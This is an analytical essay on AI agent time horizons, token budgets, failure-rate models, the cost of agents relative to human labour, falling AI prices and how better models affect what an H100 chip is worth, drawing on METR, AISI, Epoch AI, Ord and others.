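METR's trend mixes two causes, because newer models are better and can also make use of larger budgets. To see what the budget contributes, one first needs to know how many tokens a task requires. AISI examined this in July 2026, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag puzzles. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The results roughly followed a power law:

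tokens needed = c × (human time)^a

The constant c sets the level of the token requirement, and the exponent a sets how quickly it grows with task length. AISI found exponents of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times longer needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1). If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, a ten-hour task takes about 5 million to 10 million, and a 100-hour task takes about 25 million to 100 million.

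At an exponent of 1, an hour of human work takes the same number of tokens however long the task is. At 0.7, the tokens per human hour halve each time the task becomes ten times longer. Neither exponent suggests that long tasks need disproportionately more compute, at least when the agent succeeds.

In AISI's rounder illustration of the relationship, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These numbers rise faster than the exponents it reports would allow. At an exponent of 1, a task that fills a 40-hour week takes 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so it would take a billion only if the one-minute task took more than 400,000. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, fits the power law better. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens,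 or 1.5 million per hour of expert time.

The exponent may be somewhat too low, because AISI could include only tasks that some agent had solved, and the long tasks that need the most tokens are the most likely to be missing. Each point also represents the recorded success that used the fewest tokens, so a typical run uses more. AISI adds that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and that it has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity.

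### What a larger budget does to the horizon

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first and makes the time horizon look shorter than it is. AISI measured this effect on its capture-the-flag puzzles. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours at the frontier, and from about 40 minutes to about four hours for another recent model.

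These gains are large, but smaller than the power law alone would suggest. The frontier horizon grew only sevenfold with 20 times the budget. If tokens were the only obstacle, it would have grown at least 20-fold, so the agents must also have failed for reasons that more tokens did not fix. At this rate, each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the horizon by about 4.5. The budget per hour of horizon also rises, from 1.25 million tokens at the small budget to about 3.6 million at the large one.

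The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the puzzles may have become too easy to measure a horizon that long. In another post, which METR quotes, AISI reports that models without the 2.5-million-token cap succeeded so often that it could not calculate their horizons.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. AISI had earlier estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon on these puzzles had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In July it reported that, for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the earlier estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months (4.7 divided by 1.6), but the two trends may not cover the same models.

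That calculation mixes two periods. The 4.7-month doubling time covers all frontier models since late 2024, while the 60% compares two budgets for models from the past year only. The calculation should instead divide the doubling time of those recent models at the small budget. If that was four months, the doubling time at the large budget is 2.5 months, and if it was six, the result is 3.75 months. Each trend also depends on the few models that were at the frontier when they were released, so one unusual release could change it noticeably.

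METR's trend should depend less on the budget, because METR reports in its original paper that it gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. This was easy with older models, because more tokens soon stopped helping. It has become expensive to confirm for models that keep improving up to 50 million tokens or more.

### Repeated attempts on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Joel Becker recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that when METR first tested 2024 models on it, the best score kept rising along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis as METR collected more attempts per task. He and his colleagues had expected more compute to stop helping quickly, because the models made clumsy mistakes and the tasks seemed far too hard for them.

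The line shows the best of many attempts. Becker notes that a single attempt usually plateaus as it runs longer. On RE-Bench, an agent can usually see its score as it works, so it can get around this by starting again several times and keeping its best result. Without a visible score, it would have to choose among its results without knowing which was best, as a model does on an exam. A reader of the essay objected that picking the best of many attempts gives logarithmic returns at best, and that the more interesting question is whether anything scales better.

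For this reason, a program that restarts an agent may get more from a large budget than the agent alone. Becker gives other examples of agents that leave budget unused. PostTrainBench allows an agent ten hours on one H100 to improve a small language model. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while the agents spend a few dollars at most.

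This doesn't prove that agents would match people if they spent as much. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people when both spend little but worse when both spend a lot. METR also warns against reading a curve from one long run as if it came from separate runs at different budgets. An agent that knows its budget might plan differently for a short run than for a long one, as a person does with a day to finish a job rather than a week.

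### A billion tokens on MirrorCode

The largest budget in these studies comes from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a model must rebuild an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model using up to 1 billion tokens made progress that earlier models could not on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

A billion tokens is 20 times the larger of the two budgets AISI used to compare horizons on its capture-the-flag puzzles. On The Last Ones, agents used 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a billion tokens would correspond to about 670 hours of human work, or nearly 17 working weeks. The model may have used several times as many tokens per human hour, depending on how many weeks the engineer would have needed.

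MirrorCode suits very long runs because an agent can find its own mistakes by comparing its program with the original. A large program can also be built and tested one part at a time. Becker says more tokens seem most useful for large software projects of this kind and for experiments that benefit from trying many options that each take few resources. He adds that METR does not yet know where the limits are.

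### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Toby Ord's 2025 essay on the half-life of agents offered a simple explanation. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls by half over each further stretch of a fixed length, in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

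success rate = 0.5^(t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the half-life, which is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

The model shows why checking and recovery are so valuable. To complete an eight-hour task in one piece, this agent needs 16 attempts on average, or 128 hours' worth of work if every attempt runs to the end. If the task instead divides into eight one-hour parts, and the agent can reliably test each part before going on, each part takes 1.4 attempts on average. The whole task then takes about 11 hours' worth of work. The agent is no better at any single step, but after a mistake it has to redo one hour of work instead of eight.

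In a rival model, the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. An agent might make most of its fatal mistakes early, by misunderstanding the instructions or choosing a bad plan, and become more reliable once it has a working program and a set of tests. A standard formula for this adds one more number, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time, so success declines faster at first and more slowly later.

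The 80% horizon helps to tell them apart. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is about 32% of the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for GPT-5 on the original suite. But *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as only 25 minutes, or 18% of the 50% horizon. The falling-rate formula matches this ratio if k is about two-thirds, and a logistic curve of the kind METR fits to its data matches it with a suitable slope. The table shows what each curve then predicts.

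| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% | 24% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 6% | 16% |

The curves imply similar numbers of attempts per success for tasks near the horizon, but very different numbers for much longer tasks. At eight times the horizon, an agent needs about 256 attempts per success if its failure rate is constant, 16 if the rate falls, and between six and seven if the logistic curve is right. Whether agents are affordable for tasks well beyond their horizon therefore depends heavily on which curve is right. GPT-5's ratio can't show which one is, because METR took both horizons from a logistic curve it had already fitted.

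The results on individual tasks are better evidence against a single constant rate. In METR's tests, GPT-5's six runs either all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. If a single rate applied to all of these tasks, GPT-5 would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each, and all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% to 7% of them.

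GPT-5's failure rate evidently varied a lot from task to task. Such variation can also make the rate appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any single task. As length increases, an agent first stops succeeding at the tasks it finds hard, so its remaining successes come mostly from tasks that suit it. Its overall success rate then declines more slowly than any constant failure rate would predict.

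Running the agent again would also waste much of the extra compute, because GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of these tasks. Ord's formula is still useful for showing how risk builds up over a task with a known failure rate, but it describes a whole benchmark poorly.

### Dividing a task among agents

A developer can also split a large compute budget among agents that work at the same time. In the simplest arrangement, each agent attempts the whole task separately. AISI's June comparison tested this by setting one full-budget attempt against ten short ones at equal compute. The short attempts gained most on exam questions and very little on large software tasks.

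Dividing a long task among a team of agents can take more tokens than giving it to one agent. Under AISI's power law, ten one-hour tasks take as many tokens as one ten-hour task if the exponent is 1, and twice as many if it is 0.7. The agents also spend tokens explaining the work to each other, and one agent may not know something that another has learned. But the team finishes sooner, and if someone tests each part, a mistake in one part doesn't ruin the rest.

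Teams of agents should therefore do best on work that divides into parts with clear tests, such as a large program with well-defined components. METR designs its long tasks to be hard to divide. Its typical example is debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem, and each problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. On such a task, nine agents in a team of ten would spend much of their time waiting or working from outdated information. A rise in METR's time horizon is therefore a gain that a developer could not have achieved simply by adding agents.

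### Forecasts and later data

Forecasters who extended METR's trend have underestimated progress on its tasks. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. At the time, the longest was about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra then abandoned the forecast, arguing that it was no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. METR has had trouble finding tasks hard enough for Mythos 5, which supports this revision, though no measurement has confirmed it.

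*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after the January update, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL training took up a sizable share of compute. The reasoning resembles Ord's argument about the end of cheap RL scaling. METR's reports from June and November 2026 show no slowdown, but for most of the year its task suite was too easy to detect a moderate one, and the forecast also covers 2027.

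The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario made a much more aggressive forecast, which was less accurate. It assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's post read its chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. If Opus 4.5 had the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon was about one hour.

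Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend is misleading. He compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published in November on how well their own staff's agents do at real research work. METR has not measured the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from their scores on an index of many benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1 and says this is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

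The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The index may not convert well into time horizons, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, has not published similar data. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, so the difference was widening.

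### Work without a clear test

The internal figures look less bad at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably near two to four hours, which is 10 to 20 times the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon was only about five times its 80% horizon.

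A ratio that large suggests that the time a task would take a person is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at real work. The kind of task matters more. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software.

Benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes paid work difficult. METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than economically valuable work, in part because a program can score the results. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Becker and colleagues showed AI-written software changes to the people who maintain the software, and the maintainers would have rejected many that had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark.

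METR's November update included tasks of this sort. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent is likely to gain less from a larger budget on such work because it has no score to guide it. Developers also have trouble training models for this work, because it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

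## What the gains cost, against human labour and over time

Agents usually cost more to run on longer tasks, but a person would also charge more for those tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes this increase from the one that occurs when a model uses more compute for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the extra compute per human hour makes AI less competitive with people. This can be measured with the cost ratio, which is the cost of the model's work on a task divided by what a human would cost for the same task.

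The cost of a given task also usually falls over time. In the hypothetical example below, an engineer costs $120 an hour, the best agent's time horizon grows from two hours to 20 in a year, and the cost of a given task falls tenfold.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task the agent can do, in human time | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Human cost of that task | $240 | $2,400 |
| AI cost of that task | $12 | $120 |
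| Cost ratio | 5% | 5% |
| AI cost of a two-hour task | $12 | $1.20 |

A company that always gave its agents the longest tasks they could do would pay ten times as much per task. Relative to wages, the agents would cost no more than before, and the old two-hour task would cost a tenth as much.

Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then much faster as tasks near the limit of what the agent can do. With a better model, costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but his charts used made-up data. He thought the gold-medal results at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception, because that advance depended partly on spending much more on compute relative to the cost of human labour.

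### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. If a task takes a person two hours and an agent does it for $20, the agent's hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

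Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR deliberately runs its agents well past the point where they stop improving. He instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the spending allowed per task, and picked out two points on each curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot", beyond which the horizon grows more slowly than spending. At the "saturation point", spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

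| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

These figures imply that GPT-5 needed a budget of about $10 to reach a horizon of 45 minutes and $240 to reach two hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long took about 25 times the money. At its limit, o3 cost nearly three times as much as an engineer and still failed half the time.

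Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend depended partly on unsustainable spending. If so, practical uses of agents would fall increasingly behind the trend.

Ord also listed several problems with the data. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. Some models did not submit their answers until their budget had nearly run out, which made their curves look flat while they were still making progress. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would be needed to support a claim about rising costs. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a public question-and-answer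 session that February, he called his finding "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Costs in individual runs

A reply to Ord, published later in 2026, used METR's public data on individual runs. For each model, it used the successful runs on tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon. It estimated each run's cost from the token count and divided that by the human cost of the task. The median cost ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, or $3.60 for each hour the task would take a human, if an engineer costs $120 an hour. The ratio had not risen from one frontier model to the next, and among successful runs it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

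The author also calculated how quickly horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. This "affordable horizon" is the longest task for which the following chance is at least 50%:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of three-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes stay under the cap. Its chance of succeeding under the cap is 54%, so three hours is within the affordable horizon. Since 2024, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no cap. The strictest caps excluded some models but did not noticeably slow the trend.

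A cap of 1/32 of the cost of human labour is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $150 for a 40-hour task. Spending per task could still grow a great deal, but only in proportion to the human work it replaced, as Greenblatt had suspected.

### Why the two estimates differ

According to the reply, Ord's method divides the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one. METR fits its curve to the results on all its tasks, so a model's horizon can be two hours partly because it succeeded at some four-hour and eight-hour tasks. The spending limit has to be high enough to allow those long, expensive successes. Ord divided that limit by the horizon, although most runs near the horizon cost far less.

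GPT-5, for example, succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. By the reply's estimate, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of nine to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much, it could also create a false trend.

But the method explains only part of the difference. In the reply's data, GPT-5 reached a two-hour horizon with a limit of roughly $10, which is about $5 an hour by Ord's own method, compared with his figure of $120. This 24-fold difference must come from the inputs. One likely cause is the use of o1's prices, which Ord had warned about. Another is METR's revised task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours, so that two hours was no longer close to its plateau. Using the cost of individual tasks lowers the estimate from $5 to about 90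 cents an hour.

The reply also has weaknesses. Looking only at successes makes agents seem cheap, because they tend to succeed on the easier tasks of any given length, which cost less. Including failed runs raised the cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. Ratios also stayed well below one at the 80% horizon, where models succeed on most tasks and this bias matters less.

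A median cost can also understate what a company spends, because the company has to pay for every run, including a few very expensive ones. The human costs are uncertain for the longest tasks because METR has never timed most of them.

The token prices are estimates as well. METR's data give only a total token count for most runs, so the author assumed that half the tokens were input, which the model reads, and half were output, which it writes. Agents reread their history many times, and input is cheaper than output, so this assumption probably overstates their cost. For example, if input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10, the average price is $6 with an even split but $2.80 with 90% input. The author checked the estimates against exact costs for a few tasks and found them reasonable.

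These problems cast more doubt on the figure of 3% than on the flat trend. The errors could hide a real rise in the cost ratio only if they grew steadily from one model to the next. The evidence up to early 2026 therefore favors Greenblatt's account, in which agents cost more mainly because they do larger tasks.

Ord commented on a draft of the reply but does not appear to have answered it publicly. In the February discussion, he said that METR's horizons might keep growing partly because of higher inference spending, since the benchmark takes little account of cost. The results with cost caps are evidence against that explanation for the models tested so far.

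Ord's curves do show that pushing any one model to its limit is expensive, and the reply doesn't dispute this. AISI's cybersecurity agents likewise needed nearly three times as many tokens per hour of horizon at the larger of its two budgets. A customer can avoid much of this expense by giving the hardest tasks to people. METR (2026) describes a measure of AI's cost that uses the cheapest option for each problem, whether a model or a human expert.

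### Failures and checking

An agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, so a cost ratio of 3% does not mean that a company saves 97% of its wage bill. If the company can recognize failures and each new attempt is independent, the cost per success is 3% / 0.5 = 6% of the human cost. However, new attempts often repeat the same failure, as GPT-5's did on many of METR's tasks.

A person may then have to do the task after all, and someone has to check the agent's work in any case. METR points to GDPval, an OpenAI test built on professional work, which includes both expenses in its estimates of cost. A simple version of the calculation is

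total cost = cost of the attempt + cost of checking + (1 − p) × human cost

where p is the agent's chance of success. The table assumes that checking costs 20% as much as doing the task by hand. All figures are shares of the human cost.

| Agent's success rate | Total if an attempt costs 3% | Total if an attempt costs 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 70.3% |
| 80% | 43% | 40.3% |
| 95% | 28% | 25.3% |

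Making the agent ten times cheaper saves less than three points, while raising its success rate from 50% to 80% saves 30 points. A company in this position has much less reason to care about token prices than about failure rates, and good reason to pay several times more for a model that fails less often.

The true cost is higher still if the agent needs other resources. METR says a full accounting should include the cost of any experiments the agent runs, which can be large in machine-learning research.

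Nobody knows what very reliable work by agents costs. If an agent has a constant chance of failure per minute, its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. In the February discussion, the economist Basil Halperin asked about an agent that can do a 70-minute task half the time for $100. Ord answered that, with a constant failure rate, it should do a one-minute task with 99% reliability for about $1.43, which is the same hourly cost. He added that failure rates probably fall during a task. A model built on that idea gives 99% horizons that differ from METR's by a factor of 20, which makes any estimate of the cost uncertain too.

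The cost ratio also treats every hour of human work as equally valuable. Ben West, who helped develop the time-horizon measure, told Ord that it seems implausible for a task twice as long to be worth exactly twice as much. West pointed to charts that OpenAI had presented as evidence that better models pay for themselves, which showed its compute and revenue both tripling each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue and thought it more likely that growing revenue had let OpenAI buy more compute.

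### An example of a large project

Suppose a company has AI agents rewrite a large program. One engineer steers the agents for three and a half months, and the AI costs $120,000. A team would have needed a year or two to do the same work by hand.

At $120 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, an engineer costs $240,000 a year, so the AI bill equals six months of one engineer's time. As a share of the cost of doing the work by hand, the bill depends on how many people the work would have needed and for how long. It is 8% for six people over one year and 4% for six people over two. For three people over one year it is 17%, and for ten people over two years it is 2.5%.

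The AI bill doesn't include wages for the people who worked on the project. One engineer costs about $70,000 for three and a half months. If two colleagues also worked on it full time, wages come to $210,000, more than the AI bill. Wages and the AI bill together are then $330,000, or 11% to 23% of what the six-person team would have cost.

The comparison has other gaps. The human cost is only an estimate unless a team also does the work by hand, which hardly any company would pay for. The $120,000 does not include the cost of bugs that appear later. The company might also never have paid a team to spend a year or two on this work, in which case the project gives it better software but does not save it millions of dollars.

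Rewriting a program also suits agents unusually well, because they can compare the new version with the old one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) put the 50% horizon on such work at between a month and several years as of March 2026. That estimate assumes spending about as much on tokens and experiments as the human labour would cost, a cost ratio of one. The horizon at 90% reliability was probably much shorter. The company in the example spends a much smaller fraction of the human cost on AI, but an engineer steers and corrects its agents.

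### How quickly the same performance gets cheaper

In February 2026, Epoch AI objected that every model in Ord's analysis of hourly costs had been among the best available when it came out, so the analysis could not show how much cheaper the same performance becomes afterward. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score eight months later with about a ninth of the tokens, but each token cost about three times as much. The total cost therefore fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

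A larger study that September, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), found an even faster decline. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill as new models came out. That cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, which left about 8% of the original after four quarters, a 13-fold fall.

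| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Soon after a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. They suggest that the fall is steepest at first because a company can briefly charge a premium for something no competitor offers.

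These rates make Ord's worry less serious, even if his figures are right. If costs fell 13-fold a year, an agent that costs $350 an hour would match an engineer's $120 after five months. If they fell fivefold a year, it would take eight months. An agent ten times as expensive as a person would take 11 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one. The delay between when agents can do a task and when they can do it affordably would become long only if hourly costs at the frontier kept rising quickly.

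The three rates in this section can therefore all be right. METR notes that a fixed level of performance can become much cheaper while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

### Why benchmarks may exaggerate the decline

Developers make many cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A small model may match an older, larger one on a science exam but do worse on an unfamiliar job, in which case the cost of achieving that exam score has fallen further than the cost of doing the job.

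Estimates also depend on whether they use the price per token or the cost per question. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI found that the price per token fell ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Price per token leaves out the extra expense when a reasoning model writes many more tokens to reach the same score. The 13-fold estimate includes that expense because it uses the cost per question.

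Nils Lehr, a reader of the September article, asked Roodman and Bye how much of the price decline came from AI companies selling at a loss, since investors' money can lower prices without lowering the cost of the technology. The answer depends on whether losses per unit of compute have grown. A constant subsidy, such as selling everything at half its cost, would lower prices but not change how fast they fall.

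Another reader, Mira, argued that customers also pay for retries, software to manage the agent, and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of completed and checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The calculation above supports this. With a success rate of 50%, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt lowers the total only from 73% to 70.3% of the human cost.

A fixed-performance price also exists only for work that some model can already do. In Hong's tests on real tasks at Epoch AI, no model met the organization's standard for an employee, so work at that standard has no fixed-performance price yet.

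### What lowers the cost, and which changes help old chips

Epoch AI attributes the decline to smaller models, shorter reasoning, better serving software and new chips. Lower profit margins may also contribute, since Roodman and Bye suggest that competition soon ends the premium a company can charge at first. Not all of these causes affect the owner of an old chip in the same way.

| Cause | What changes | Does it help chips already installed? |
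|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Fewer calculations per token | Yes |
| Shorter reasoning | Fewer tokens per task | Yes |
| Better serving software | More tokens per hour from each chip | Usually |
| New chips | More calculations per dollar | No |
| Lower profit margins | A lower price for the same work | No |

Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one. The smaller model needs fewer calculations per token, so an H100 can produce more tokens per hour. These gains probably have a limit. Epoch AI expects that models below some size cannot be strong general agents, however well developers distill them.

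Shorter reasoning saves chip time because the model generates fewer tokens. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath case, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens, since the price per token rose.

Serving software runs a finished model for its users. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all together, which takes less time than producing them one by one. Other methods save memory. While a model works, the chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and this store can grow very large for an agent with a long history. Compressing the store, or moving part of it to cheaper memory, lets one chip serve more users. These savings should be especially useful on an H100, which has less memory than its successors. But engineers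 may put most of their effort into tuning software for the newest chips, and some techniques need hardware that older chips lack.

New chips lower the cost of AI work without making old chips more productive. They lower the price that owners of old chips have to match.

A rough calculation suggests that new chips cause only a small part of the decline in AI's price. Roodman and Bye found that the exponential rate of decline is six times as high for AI's price as for the price of compute. If AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, compute therefore gets about 1.53 times cheaper, because 1.53 to the sixth power is about 13. That leaves about an 8.5-fold annual fall (13 divided by 1.53) from everything else, including smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and changes in profit margins.

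That calculation uses a general price series for compute, but new AI chips may improve faster than the series implies, particularly for agents. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which calculations per second don't measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore seem to have a larger advantage in running agents than their calculation speeds suggest, and they probably account for a larger share of the fall in agents' costs than of the fall in the cost of answering exam questions.

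## How better models change what an existing chip is worth

A better model can make an H100 far more useful without earning its owner more money, because someone else may keep the gain. People who argue about the value of chips often confuse four quantities. Suppose an agent uses an H100 for one hour (the figures are illustrative).

- The value to the user is what the finished work is worth, say $30.
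- The seller's revenue is what the user pays for the tokens, say $6.
- The rent is what the seller pays the chip's owner, say $2.35.
- The book value is what the chip cost, minus the depreciation its owner has charged so far. If an H100 cost $40,000 and the owner spreads that evenly over six years, the book value after three years is $20,000.

If a better model raises the value of a chip's work from $30 to $60, the chip's book value doesn't rise, and its rent rises only if someone has to bid more to get it.

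### The worth of a chip to its owner

An owner who rents out a chip should value it by the rents it will earn, less the cost of keeping it running. Money that arrives later counts for less, so the owner discounts it:

worth = sum over each remaining year t of h × (rₜ − c) / (1 + d)^t

Here h is the number of hours rented per year, rₜ is the hourly rent in year t, c is the running cost per hour and d is the discount rate.

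Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) puts the running cost of an older chip at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data center, and assumes that customers rent it 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. The table applies those figures to a three-year-old H100, with a 10% discount rate and no resale value at the end.

| Hourly rent | Years left | Worth now |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 throughout | 3 | $39,600 |
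| $2.35 throughout | 3 | $29,700 |
| $2.35 throughout | 5 | $45,300 |
| $2.35, then $1.60, then $1.00 | 3 | $19,700 |
| $1.00, then $0.70 for two years | 3 | $6,200 |

Two extra years of work add more to a chip's value than a rise in rent from $2.35 to $3.00. The value also depends heavily on future rents, which nobody can observe. The second and fourth rows, for example, have the same rent today but differ by $10,000 in value.

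### Patel's argument

"An H100 is worth more today than it was three years ago," Patel said in March 2026. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.4, which uses fewer parameters per token, so an H100 can produce more tokens with it, and each token is more useful. Patel guessed that customers might have spent a few billion dollars a year on GPT-4 tokens, or perhaps tens of billions, and that the figure for GPT-5.4 was probably above $100 billion, though adoption takes time. He argued that while chips are scarce, the value of the tokens they can produce sets their price.

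Patel's claim is wrong if it is about rents. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought in late 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and might earn about $12,000 in each of the next three. Discounted at 10%, those earnings made the new chip worth about $78,000. A three-year-old H100 with three years left would have to rent for an average of about $5.50 an hour to be worth that much. The claim makes more sense if it is about the value of the chip's output.

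Some parts of his argument are also stronger than others. Smaller models and better software let an old chip produce more, and agents have made tokens more useful. Both changes raise the value to the user, and perhaps the seller's revenue, but they raise the chip's rent only when chips are scarce. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* (2026) credited that spring's higher prices to the chip shortage, better reasoning models and better software, but a price alone can't show how much each contributed.

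### When new chips are plentiful

If anyone can rent a new chip, nobody will pay more for an old one than the same output would cost on the new one:

highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip × (old chip's output / new chip's output)

Suppose a new chip rents for $4 an hour and produces eight times as many tokens as an H100. The H100 can rent for at most $0.50 an hour. If a better model doubles the output of both chips, the ratio and the limit stay the same. The limit is also still $0.50 if users value each token ten times as highly, as long as the new chip still rents for $4.

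Patel said that if the supply of new chips were unlimited, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026, with Blackwell chips in mass use, and $0.70 in 2027, once Rubin chips followed. He put the full cost of an H100, including its purchase, at $1.40 an hour over five years. The table's last row uses Patel's rents, at which the chip is worth about $6,200.

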